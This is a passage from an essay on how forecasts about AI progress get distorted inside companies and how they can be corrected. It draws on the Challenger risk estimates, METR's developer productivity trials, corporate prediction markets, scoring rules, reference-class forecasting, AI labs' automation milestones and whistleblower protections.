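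METR's time horizon fits this pattern. METR produces the measurements, and it was METR that complained that other people overstate their precision.

Working closely on AI did not keep early researchers from being too optimistic. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wrote their own programs, yet Simon's prediction of when a computer would become world chess champion was about thirty years too early. Hubert Dreyfus, who doubted such predictions, was a philosopher who had built no AI systems. People who build a system know its faults, but they may still be too optimistic because they have staked years of their careers on it.

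### One in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the commission's report, compared estimates of the chance that a flight would end with the loss of the shuttle and its crew. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100, and management at 1 in 100,000. If management had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

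Past flights gave the engineers' figure some support. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature rockets, and that very careful inspection might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that the shuttle carried people, so its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be close to 1.

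The shuttle's 24 earlier flights had all returned safely, but this could hardly settle the argument, because the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is 79% if the risk per flight is 1 in 100 and almost 100% if it is 1 in 100,000. Near failures were much better evidence. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Officials noted that the erosion had gone only a third as deep as the cut that made a seal fail in a test, and called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the seals were not supposed to erode at all, so any erosion meant something was wrong.

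He also collected estimates of the chance that the shuttle's main engines would cause a mission to fail:

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall center | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, presumably knew them best, but their estimate of the chance of failure was 33 times lower than that of the engineers at Marshall. People who cite Feynman's comparison as one between engineers and managers usually leave this out. Rocketdyne's engineers may have been influenced by working for the company that sold the engines, or they may have had good reasons that Feynman didn't record.

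NASA had also given up the analysis that might have exposed the disagreement earlier. According to *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, a paper in NASA's archive, early risk estimates for the Apollo moon programme were disturbingly high, and NASA stopped making them to avoid public concern. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, NASA's former head of reliability, as saying that "statistics don't count for anything."

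The engineers turned out to be too optimistic as well. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) used thirty years of flight experience to recalculate the risk at each stage of the programme. The recalculated risk for the first flight was 1 in 12, according to *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014). By that figure, the engineers had understated the risk by a factor of about eight and management by more than 8,000. The figure may be somewhat high, since at 1 in 12 the chance of 24 safe flights is only 12%. Engineers can only count the dangers they have noticed, and Benjamin and colleagues estimate that just before the Challenger flight the real risk was about five times what a detailed analysis would have predicted at the time.

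### Why bad news doesn't travel

People dislike passing on bad news even when it isn't their fault. In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named this the MUM effect, for keeping "mum about undesirable messages". Mark Keil, an information systems researcher, and several colleagues later studied it in software projects. In a 2003 paper, Jeff Smith and Keil treated reporting as a chain of decisions. Someone has to notice that the project is in trouble, think that somebody ought to report it, feel personally responsible for doing so, and overcome their reluctance. If each of these four steps happens 80% of the time, the report reaches a manager only 41% of the time.

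Managers also soften the news before they pass it upward. Andrew Snow, Keil and Linda Wallace surveyed software project managers for a 2007 paper and found that the managers biased about 60% of their status reports. Optimistic bias was more than twice as common as pessimistic bias. A manager might exaggerate trouble to get more time or staff, so a gloomy report may be biased too.

Frances Milliken and two colleagues interviewed 40 employees, mostly in professional jobs, for a study published in 2003. Of these, 34 said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with their boss. Their most common fear was being seen as troublemakers or complainers. The sample was small, but the fear is easy to recognise in AI, where an engineer who questioned the date a company had just given its investors would be contradicting the boss on a matter worth billions of dollars. American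 computer scientists who thought their colleagues had overstated the Japanese threat did not tell a newspaper so until 1992, and then only anonymously.

Owning company shares makes silence more attractive to technical staff. An engineer who holds $2 million in shares and thinks speaking out carries a 10% chance of losing them would face an expected cost of $200,000. The engineer would bear all of that cost, while almost all the benefit of a more accurate forecast would go to other people.

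At OpenAI this fear had a basis in the company's exit agreements. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* project, refused, although he believed this would cost him about 85% of his family's wealth.

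Sam Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares, and that he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause. Vox then reported that his signature was on company documents that gave OpenAI the power to take back shares. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares, and released them from the promise unless the agreement bound both sides. Even if Altman's account was true, the threat of losing shares could keep people quiet without being carried out.

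Kokotajlo had left because he expected AGI soon and had lost confidence that OpenAI would handle it responsibly. So the clause could have suppressed a warning that public forecasts were too late as easily as one that they were too early. After OpenAI withdrew it, staff were still bound by confidentiality agreements and had careers to protect. When 13 current and former employees of AI companies signed a public letter about such restrictions in June 2024, six withheld their names.

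### Ten people with private doubts

People also keep quiet because they think nobody agrees with them. James Westphal and Michael Bednar found this in a 2005 study of outside directors of American companies. When a company was doing badly, directors tended to underestimate how many of their fellow directors shared their concerns about its strategy, which made them less likely to speak up.

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model in which a group's behavior can depend on one person. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before they will. Suppose ten engineers all doubt their company's forecast, and their thresholds for saying so are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The engineer with threshold 0 speaks first, which prompts the engineer with threshold 1, then the one with threshold 2, and so on until all ten have spoken.

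Suppose a second company has the same thresholds, except that the 1 is a 2. The first engineer still speaks, but nobody joins in because everyone else is waiting for at least two people to speak. A manager would see ten worried engineers in the first company and only one, who seems like a crank, in the second. Yet the two groups have the same doubts and almost the same courage, with an average threshold of 4.5 in the first and 4.6 in the second.

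If a respected outsider then voices the same doubt, there are two voices, and both engineers with a threshold of 2 speak. That makes four voices, enough for the engineers with thresholds of 3 and 4, and soon all ten have spoken. The model can't predict what a particular team will do, because real people also care who is speaking, not just how many. But it does explain how a company can seem united behind a date and then suddenly appear divided.

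Silence from technical staff is poor evidence that a forecast is sound. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a project is in serious trouble. If staff would speak out 30% of the time when a project is in serious trouble and 5% of the time when it isn't, their silence should lower the outsider's estimate only to 42%.

### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

An engineer's doubt or enthusiasm about AI can still be wrong. METR directly tested whether skilled people can judge how AI affects their own work. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced programmers who maintained large open-source projects. The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

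Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided, with equal odds, whether the developer could use AI on each task. Because the developers defined the tasks first, they couldn't make AI look better by choosing different work afterwards. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers also asked 54 machine learning experts and 34 economists to predict the result.

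Here are the results for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI:

| | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. It increased their time by 19%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so the true effect may have been small, but even a 2% slowdown is far from a 20% saving.

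Screen recordings showed that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and sitting idle. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code. They also knew things about their projects that nobody had written down, so the AI couldn't use that knowledge. Becker and colleagues warn that AI might well help people working on small new projects or on code they don't know.

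In a note about how it presented the trial, METR (2025) called "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust lesson than "AI slows down developers", though many readers remembered the slowdown.

### The follow-up

That slowdown no longer describes current tools. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer AI, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the original study took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than these estimates.

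The study was hard to run because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, perhaps also because METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it, and another finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Some ran several AI agents at once, so they struggled to say how long each task had taken.

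If developers withhold tasks that AI speeds up, an experiment can understate how much time AI saves. Suppose a developer has 20 tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI, and AI halves the time for ten of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true average saving is 25%. If the developer withholds five of the tasks that AI speeds up, the experiment measures a saving of about 17%.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, tried to correct for some of this. It started from an overall speed-up of about 6% and produced estimates of 5% to 25%, depending on the context. Its author deliberately chose assumptions that favour a large effect, so the top of that range isn't a best guess.

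METR concluded that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than in early 2025, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much faster. The 19% slowdown applies to models that developers have since replaced.

### When staff were ahead of outsiders

Some people kept using the original trial to dismiss what staff at AI companies reported. A forum commenter in *wunan's shortform*, for example, rejected claims of large productivity gains at Anthropic, arguing that METR had shown people overestimate such effects. That was a good reason to doubt the size of the claims, but a trial of early-2025 tools couldn't show that newer tools brought little or no gain.

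Zvi notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration before it found in November that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. Anthropic had published an estimated speedup of at least 1.5 times in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's report. The outsiders who were surprised had discounted that estimate, understandably, because an AI company gains a lot from appearing to move fast.

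Staff also had data that outsiders lacked. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote that outsiders struggle to judge the pace because most research happens inside the companies. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 times with Claude Haiku 5.5, and that METR reached 1.9 by including newer, unreleased models. The confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so the difference between the two estimates means little. But the unreleased models made it hard to argue that Claude Mythos had been a single jump and that the underlying rate had not changed. As Zvi points out, someone could argue this from the public models alone.

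A forecaster needs to know whether an advance was a single jump or an increase in the rate of progress. Suppose a milestone was 48 months away at the old rate. A single jump worth six months of progress would cut that to 42 months, but doubling the rate would cut it to 24.

Still, staff were better at judging the direction of AI's effect on their work than its size. Anthropic employees informally estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive, but METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence. McCandlish himself said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

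### When staff judgement deserves weight

The developers in METR's trial were quite good at predicting how long their tasks would take. Their predictions had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, where 1 would be perfect. They had finished hundreds of similar tasks and had seen how long each one took. But nobody does the same task twice, once with AI and once without, so they had never been able to check their sense of AI's effect.

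An engineer who says that a demonstration took thirty attempts, or that a new model failed its tests, is describing an event that a colleague could confirm. An estimate of how much AI speeds up a whole company is much less reliable, and even a careful survey may not fix that. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people are poorly calibrated on such questions. Staff have no past cases to learn from when they predict the year AGI will arrive, so their main advantage is that they know about recent results sooner.

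An employee who owns shares has a financial interest in the product's success, so their statement that it isn't ready deserves more weight than their claim that it will change the world. Engineers at rival companies who report the same obstacle also give an outsider more evidence than ten engineers who watched the same failed run, because those ten reports amount to roughly one piece of evidence.

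An outsider who spoke to the shuttle engineers in 1985 should have believed them about the damaged seals. The outsider should also have treated their risk estimate of 1 in 100 as a minimum, because it left out any problems they had not yet found.

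## Correcting a forecast inside the organisation

According to his 1988 memoir, Feynman met three Marshall engineers together with their manager and asked each of them to write on a slip of paper the chance that an engine failure would cut a flight short. The engineers' answers nearly agreed once he had put them in the same form. The manager wrote that he could not quantify it, and when Feynman pressed him, he gave a chance hundreds of times smaller than the engineers' estimates.

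Any manager can do what the famous physicist did at NASA. The manager can ask a question with a date and a clear test, such as "Will the new model pass its release tests by 30 September?", and have people answer separately, before they hear each other's answers. If someone outside the chain of command collects the answers and reports only the spread, nobody has to speak first. In both of Granovetter's imaginary companies, the manager would have learned from such a poll that ten people had doubts.

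Anonymity is hard to keep in a small team, where an engineer who mentions a failed evaluation may be the only person who ran it. It also doesn't correct honest mistakes, like that of the developers who thought AI had made them faster. And because nobody is held to an anonymous answer, a bored engineer can write down any number. Prediction markets and scoring rules are meant to give people a reason to think before they answer.

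### How a price becomes a probability

Suppose a contract pays $1 if the model passes by 30 September and nothing if it doesn't. An engineer who puts the chance at 20% expects the contract to pay 20 cents on average. If it trades at 80 cents, she can sell it and expect to gain 60 cents. Her sale pushes the price down, and trading continues until the people who think the price too high balance those who think it too low. A price of 35 cents means a probability of only roughly 35%, because traders with more money have more influence and cautious ones stop before the price reaches the figure they believe.

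Bo Cowgill helped build Google's prediction market as an employee and later studied it as an economist. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) compares it with markets at Ford and Koch Industries, a maker of basic materials. Google let all its staff trade, using play money that the company converted into raffle tickets for $10,000 of prizes each quarter. To bet against a project, a trader swapped one unit of play money for a "yes" and a "no" contract and sold the "yes". Koch had only 57 traders, so it used software that always offered a price and adjusted it after each trade. Ford used the same software.

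At each company, the researchers compared the market with a forecast managers already had, using mean squared error (the average squared difference between forecast and outcome).

| Market | Compared with | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, weekly car sales | Official expert forecast | 25% |
| Google, demand for products | Ranges set by an in-house expert | 27% |
| Koch, economic figures in ranges | Ranges set by an in-house expert | 8% |
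| Koch, economic figures above or below a threshold | Threshold set in-house | 9% |

The Ford comparison matters most, because Ford takes its official forecast very seriously and plans production around it. It is also the least certain, because it covers only 13 weeks of sales for six models. If the two forecasts were equally good, a gap that large would still occur by chance about one time in ten. The improvement is also modest, since a 25% cut in squared error reduces a typical miss of 100 cars to about 87. The results for Google and Koch are statistically stronger, but the experts there may have put less effort into choosing a range than Ford's experts put into a forecast.

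Google's traders were too optimistic, above all about deadlines. The researchers estimated that when a contract implied a 50% chance of a project finishing on time, it did so in only about a quarter of cases. Project members, their friends and new employees tended to bet on success, while long-serving programmers at headquarters bet against it and made better returns. The bias almost disappeared over the two and a half years of data, as traders gained experience and the unsuccessful ones dropped out. Ford's market in new car features, such as a built-in vacuum cleaner, was badly overpriced, but the data cover only its first 15 days, so nobody knows whether it would have improved too.

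At Google, staff further from a project corrected its forecast, and they could do so only because the company let them see how projects were going. An AI developer that shares news of a training run only with the team running it would exclude the traders it most needs to correct its forecast.

### Why companies dropped them

A prediction market led Google's executives to act at least once. They had failed for six quarters in a row to hire a senior manager, and the traders gave them little chance of succeeding. One executive told a company meeting that he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing". The executives changed the kind of candidate they were looking for and made the hire the next quarter.

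Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four other companies where senior managers instead closed or limited a prediction market after it forecast trouble with a project. One of those projects became a well-known debacle, but they cannot name it, so outsiders cannot check their account. Embarrassment is one possible reason, but they also suggest that executives may already know about the problem and not want the whole staff to know. A company may also benefit from overly hopeful staff if hope makes them work harder.

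According to Schwarz, in *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*, Google's first market closed in 2011 because American gambling law kept its creators from launching it to the public, as they had always intended, and they moved on. Schwarz built a second one in 2020, and about 15,000 employees had used it by late 2022, but he had difficulty with managers. At Waymo, where he had tried a prototype, a vice-president agreed that the forecasts would help divisions share safety figures, then said that his division's aim was to restrict such information. Most of the managers who forecast Google's need for data centres accepted that a market would be more accurate. But hundreds of people used those forecasts, and the managers' incentives were to make them easy to explain and adjust.

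In 2022 Schwarz ran a contest on language models, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which alarmed Google's leadership. Employees close to the technology were much less surprised than their managers. The contest should have passed on what they expected, but its questions were about Google's own models and products. Schwarz now thinks he should have asked about OpenAI and Microsoft. Managers are easier to persuade with forecasts about a competitor because these embarrass nobody at the company, but they would not correct the company's own dates.

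At least two AI developers have run internal prediction markets recently. Google was still running its second in August 2024, and that summer an Anthropic employee announced that Anthropic had started one with a "focus on decision-makers". There seems to be no public record of how accurate Anthropic's market has been, or whether staff can bet on the dates in the company's own forecasts.

### Paying for an honest number

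A company can also score each person's forecast directly, for example with the Brier score. This is a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

Take an engineer who believes that the model has a 20% chance of passing on time, in a company whose official figure is 80%.

| What she reports | Penalty if it passes | Penalty if it doesn't | Expected penalty |
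|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.52 |

The last column weights the two outcomes by her own belief, so the honest report costs 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. In general, if she believes *p* and reports *q*, her expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

She can't change the first term on the right. The second is zero only when she reports what she believes. Repeating the official figure makes it 0.6², or 0.36.

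She will still repeat it if pleasing her manager is worth more to her than avoiding 0.36 points of penalty. Suppose the company takes $1,000 off her bonus for each point, so that honesty saves her $360 on average. If she wants a promotion worth $20,000, and contradicting her manager lowers her chance of getting it by two percentage points, honesty also costs her $400 on average.

Weaker pressure distorts her answer too. Suppose the manager's goodwill is worth 0.02 for every ten points she moves toward the official figure. Going all the way to 80% would gain her 0.12 but lose her 0.36, so she won't do that. Moving from 20% to 30% gains her 0.02 and loses her only 0.01, and 30% is her best answer. If everyone on the team does this, the average is ten points too high, even though each person has exaggerated only slightly.

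The company can remove the pressure by having an outsider keep the scores, so that managers see the forecasts without the names. But a forecast about 2030 can't be scored until 2030, when the engineer may work somewhere else. A single result can also mislead. If she gives the model a 20% chance of passing and it passes, she could look foolish even if 20% was the right forecast. Scores become informative over dozens of questions that resolve within months, so they work much better for deadlines and test results than for the arrival of AGI.

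### The record of similar projects

Everyone on a team may share a mistake in good faith. In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was helping to write a school curriculum, and he asked his colleagues to write down how long it would take. Their answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, who had given a similar figure, how long other such teams had needed. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team continued anyway and took eight years to finish.

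In a paper of 1979, Kahneman and Amos Tversky turned this into a procedure, now called reference-class forecasting. The forecaster chooses a class of similar projects, finds out how long they took, and then moves the plan's own estimate toward the average of the class:

corrected estimate = class average + *r* × (plan − class average)

Here *r* is the correlation between earlier plans and earlier results. If a plan allows 12 months, similar projects took 30 on average and *r* is 0.3, the corrected estimate is 30 − 0.3 × 18, or about 25 months. If earlier plans had been no guide to results, *r* would be zero and the forecaster would ignore the plan and use the 30-month average. For developers predicting single tasks in METR's first trial, the correlation was about 0.6, which would give 19 months here, but hardly anyone predicts a large research project that well.

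The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg made the method official policy in Britain. In his 2004 guidance for the Department for Transport, he used the record of past rail projects to calculate how much planners should add to a budget. They should add 40% for an even chance of staying within the new budget, and 57% for an 80% chance. For a proposed tram line in Edinburgh, adding 57% to the basic estimate of £255 million gave £400 million.

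British rail planners had dozens of finished railways to learn from. Someone forecasting whether a new paradigm will produce human-level AI has no such list, and can get almost any answer by choosing a different reference class. One possible class is the four older approaches of heuristic search, perceptrons, expert systems and logic programming, none of which produced human-level AI. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule for small samples, adds one success and one failure to the count, which gives a probability of 1 in 6, or 17%. Another class is the five AI benchmarks for which the AI Digest collected forecasts for the end of 2025. AI reached or beat the median forecast on four of them, so the same rule gives 5 in 7, or 71%. Neither class is a fair comparison, because the older approaches used different methods with a tiny fraction of the computing power, and doing well on a benchmark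 is a far smaller achievement than human-level AI.

The method is still useful for the ordinary parts of a forecast. A developer knows how long its last ten models took to get from the end of training to release, and how often a promising small experiment still worked at full scale. If a date for AGI requires each of these to go better than it ever has, a manager can see that without deciding what AGI should be compared to.

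A pre-mortem is a way to identify problems that don't appear in the record. The psychologist Gary Klein proposed that before a project starts, its leader should ask team members to imagine that it has already failed and each write down why, which makes raising doubts part of the task. The evidence for the technique is modest. Klein cited a 1989 experiment to claim that it makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for an outcome, but the experiment measured the reasons people gave without checking whether they were right. In a 2010 test that Klein helped to run, pre-mortems lowered people's confidence in a plan more than listing its pros and cons did, which is an improvement only if they were overconfident. A pre-mortem also produces a list of dangers, which someone still has to translate into a forecast date.

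### OpenAI's research intern

A company can also state in advance the milestones it expects along the way. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* recounts that in October 2025 Sam Altman set two targets for OpenAI: an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached the first target, "according to our measurements".

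OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify what share of such tasks the system must complete or how much help it may have. In March, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) had described the target as an "autonomous" intern. An intern who works under direction can be autonomous in some sense, but most people would expect different things from the two descriptions.

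Much of OpenAI's evidence concerns how much its researchers use AI. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday, including any time agents spent on failed work. eWeek points out that this measures how much work people hand over, and doesn't mean the agents could replace three researchers for each one employed.

OpenAI's figures on whether agents succeed are closer to the definition and less favourable. Over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI later calculated that agents completed 35% of tasks of that length in October. Those tasks take at most one working day, not "a few". An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out uncertain results, which can change the rate considerably. If 30 tasks in 100 clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 30 are uncertain, the published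 rate would be 43%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 60%.

OpenAI met its target if "can carry out" means that agents sometimes do. If it had promised in 2025 that agents would complete, without intervention, half of a random sample of tasks that take a researcher two to five days, it would almost certainly have missed that target, based on these figures. It deserves credit for publishing the intervention rate, which lets readers make this argument.

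If the forecast had been wrong, the success rates would have stayed low or flat from January to July. OpenAI's researchers would have known, but the public might not have, because OpenAI was not obliged to publish bad figures and, without a pass mark, could have announced success on weaker results.

The March 2028 target has the same weakness. The automated researcher is to "further progress on deep learning and alignment" under human supervision, but OpenAI doesn't say how much progress, or compared with what. OpenAI reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what its agents write. If that were still true in late 2027, it would be weak evidence against the target, because a planning decision such as abandoning a line of research may take only one sentence. A better test would be to have agents and senior researchers rank the same proposed experiments, then run them all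 and compare the rankings with the results.

### Anthropic's index

Eleven days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic published a different kind of measure, the R&D Automation Index. It estimates how much of Anthropic's AI research and development Claude performs, on a scale from no AI involvement (AL0) to full autonomy (AL5). The scale comes from Epoch AI, and OpenAI also used Epoch AI's list of research tasks to sort its agents' work.

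According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" a piece of work at level AL4, where it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL3, it does large portions under close direction. The share of work that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, and more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. None was at AL5, where AI would also find the problem and put the solution into use. "Leads" is therefore a generous word for carrying out tasks that a person chose.

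Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* draws on Slack messages and other internal records, which the company's own models rated. An AI that judges how much AI contributed may be biased, but the low starting figure is evidence against one kind of bias. If the rater had regularly classified AI collaboration as AI leadership, it would have found more than 1% in February, unless there was very little collaboration to misclassify. This argument holds only if the rater and its instructions were the same for both months.

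Even an honest rating of the share of work Claude leads could mislead. Suppose staff do the same 100 units of work as before and give Claude another 35 units of small jobs that nobody used to have time for. Claude then leads 35 of 135 units, or 26%, without having taken over any of the work staff already did. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies track several measures, including the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computing, rather than to people. Companies can calculate that share without judging who led what, although it also rises when chips become more expensive.

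Anthropic had not said in advance what the index should reach by August, so the 26% result could not show a forecast to be wrong. Anthropic plans to publish the index regularly, so it can test forecasts from now on. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated Anthropic's automation shares and arrived at late 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. If the share of work at AL4 stalls at 30%, or if AL5 stays at zero through 2027, the published figures will show that their calculation was wrong. OpenAI set the date for its milestone a year ahead, but its test was loose enough to pass. A company would learn more than either has by fixing both a date and a strict test in advance.

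### Estimates that stay inside

These methods can correct the forecast inside an organisation without correcting the one it gives the public. An engineer may persuade her manager with an estimate of 20%, and the manager may then change the internal schedule but tell investors nothing. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that public evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

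Some of this secrecy is for legal reasons. Google never opened markets on the objectives most relevant to its share price, such as advertising revenue, because an accurate price would have been inside information. Anthropic now also has public shareholders. If the price in its internal market implied a 20% chance of meeting a release date that executives had announced, the company might have to disclose this to shareholders, bar the traders from dealing in its stock, or do without the market.

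## Correcting a forecast in public and through outside assessors

In August 1984, when expert systems were attracting heavy investment, the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a panel on "the dark ages of AI" at its conference in Austin, Texas. Drew McDermott of Yale, who chaired it, said that people who had been in the field for more than a few years were deeply uneasy because they thought the public expected too much.

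He described the worst that might happen within five years. DARPA's Strategic Computing programme would collapse when its vehicles failed to drive, Japan's Fifth Generation would go nowhere and every start-up would fail. Nobody would fund anything called AI, so researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. Some people already called this an "AI winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists had begun to warn about.

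McDermott was too hopeful in thinking that even a mild version of the worst case was unlikely. The market for Lisp machines, expensive computers built for AI programming, collapsed in 1987, and DARPA cut much of its AI spending soon afterwards. But companies kept using expert systems, and the Fifth Generation project lasted until 1992, so the worst case never fully happened.

The panellists had little to gain from their warning. One of them, John McDermott, had built R1, the program that saved DEC millions of dollars a year. Another, Roger Schank, had founded an AI company. Schank said he became scared when big corporations set up AI groups staffed by people with no training in the subject. But the panellists were talking mostly to other AI researchers, and none controlled a large budget. The industry kept growing for about three more years.

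### Reviewers who advised the funders

Two earlier corrections had much more effect because the people paying for the research had asked for them. In 1964 the US agencies funding machine translation wanted advice on whether to continue, so the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Labs.

The committee reported in 1966 that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. In one test it cited, readers of raw machine output were 21% slower and scored 29% lower on comprehension than readers of a human translation. The committee also found that the government had plenty of human translators. It saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation", and recommended paying for basic research on language and for tools to help human translators.

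Funders acted mainly on the negative half of this advice, and American research on machine translation nearly stopped for more than a decade. The committee forecast translation quality well, since nobody produced reliable translations of general text for decades, but it was wrong about usefulness. By 1970 a program called Systran was translating Russian for the US Air Force, whose analysts often needed only a rough idea of what an article was about. In 1977 a Canadian system, Météo, began translating weather forecasts from English into French, which it did well because forecasts use few words and repeat the same sentence patterns. ALPAC had little reason to look for uses like weather forecasting because it had studied the American government's need for Russian science.

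Britain's Science Research Council asked Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge who worked outside AI, for his personal view of the field. It published his report in 1973 with comments from AI researchers. Lighthill divided AI into three parts. He approved of advanced automation, such as machines that read printed characters, and of computer models of the brain and nervous system. He was scathing about the work meant to connect the two, especially general-purpose robots. He thought much of it had failed because methods that worked on small problems could not handle the combinatorial growth in possibilities on larger ones.

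John McCarthy, the American AI pioneer, replied that Lighthill had left out the field's main subject, which was how any system, living or not, can solve problems intelligently. Researchers had also known about combinatorial growth from the start. But McCarthy conceded that the flaws in Lighthill's critique did not prove that all was well with AI.

AI research survived at only a few British universities, including Edinburgh, Essex and Sussex, until the Alvey programme restored funding in 1983. Historians disagree about how much of this decline Lighthill caused, because Edinburgh's researchers had already fallen out with one another and the council had doubts before it approached him. He was largely right about the methods of the time, but he went too far in treating their failure as a reason to stop studying general methods. Researchers who continued to study general methods later made neural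 networks work on images, speech and text.

Research can still be worth funding when forecasts of its success are far too early. For example, a programme might cost $10 million a year for ten years and be worth $2 billion if it succeeded. If a reviewer lowers its chance of success from 50% to 10%, its expected value falls from $1 billion to $200 million, which is still twice the cost. The funder might reasonably cut the budget or choose different projects, but would need a further argument to end funding for the field. Both reviews led funders to skip that argument, partly because each was the only assessment they had commissioned.

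### What the law protects

Pierce and Lighthill did not work for the people whose forecasts they criticised. Employees who do the same risk their jobs, and until 2024 some at OpenAI also risked their shares. The 13 current and former employees who published the "Right to Warn" letter that June asked AI companies to accept four principles:

- Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk.
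- They would give staff an anonymous way to raise such concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent body.
- They would support open criticism, as long as staff protected trade secrets.
- They would not punish staff who went public with confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

The signatories pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the dangers they feared did not involve illegal acts.

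California partly closed that gap with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety incidents at frontier AI developers. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property in a single incident. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to act, but not to the press.

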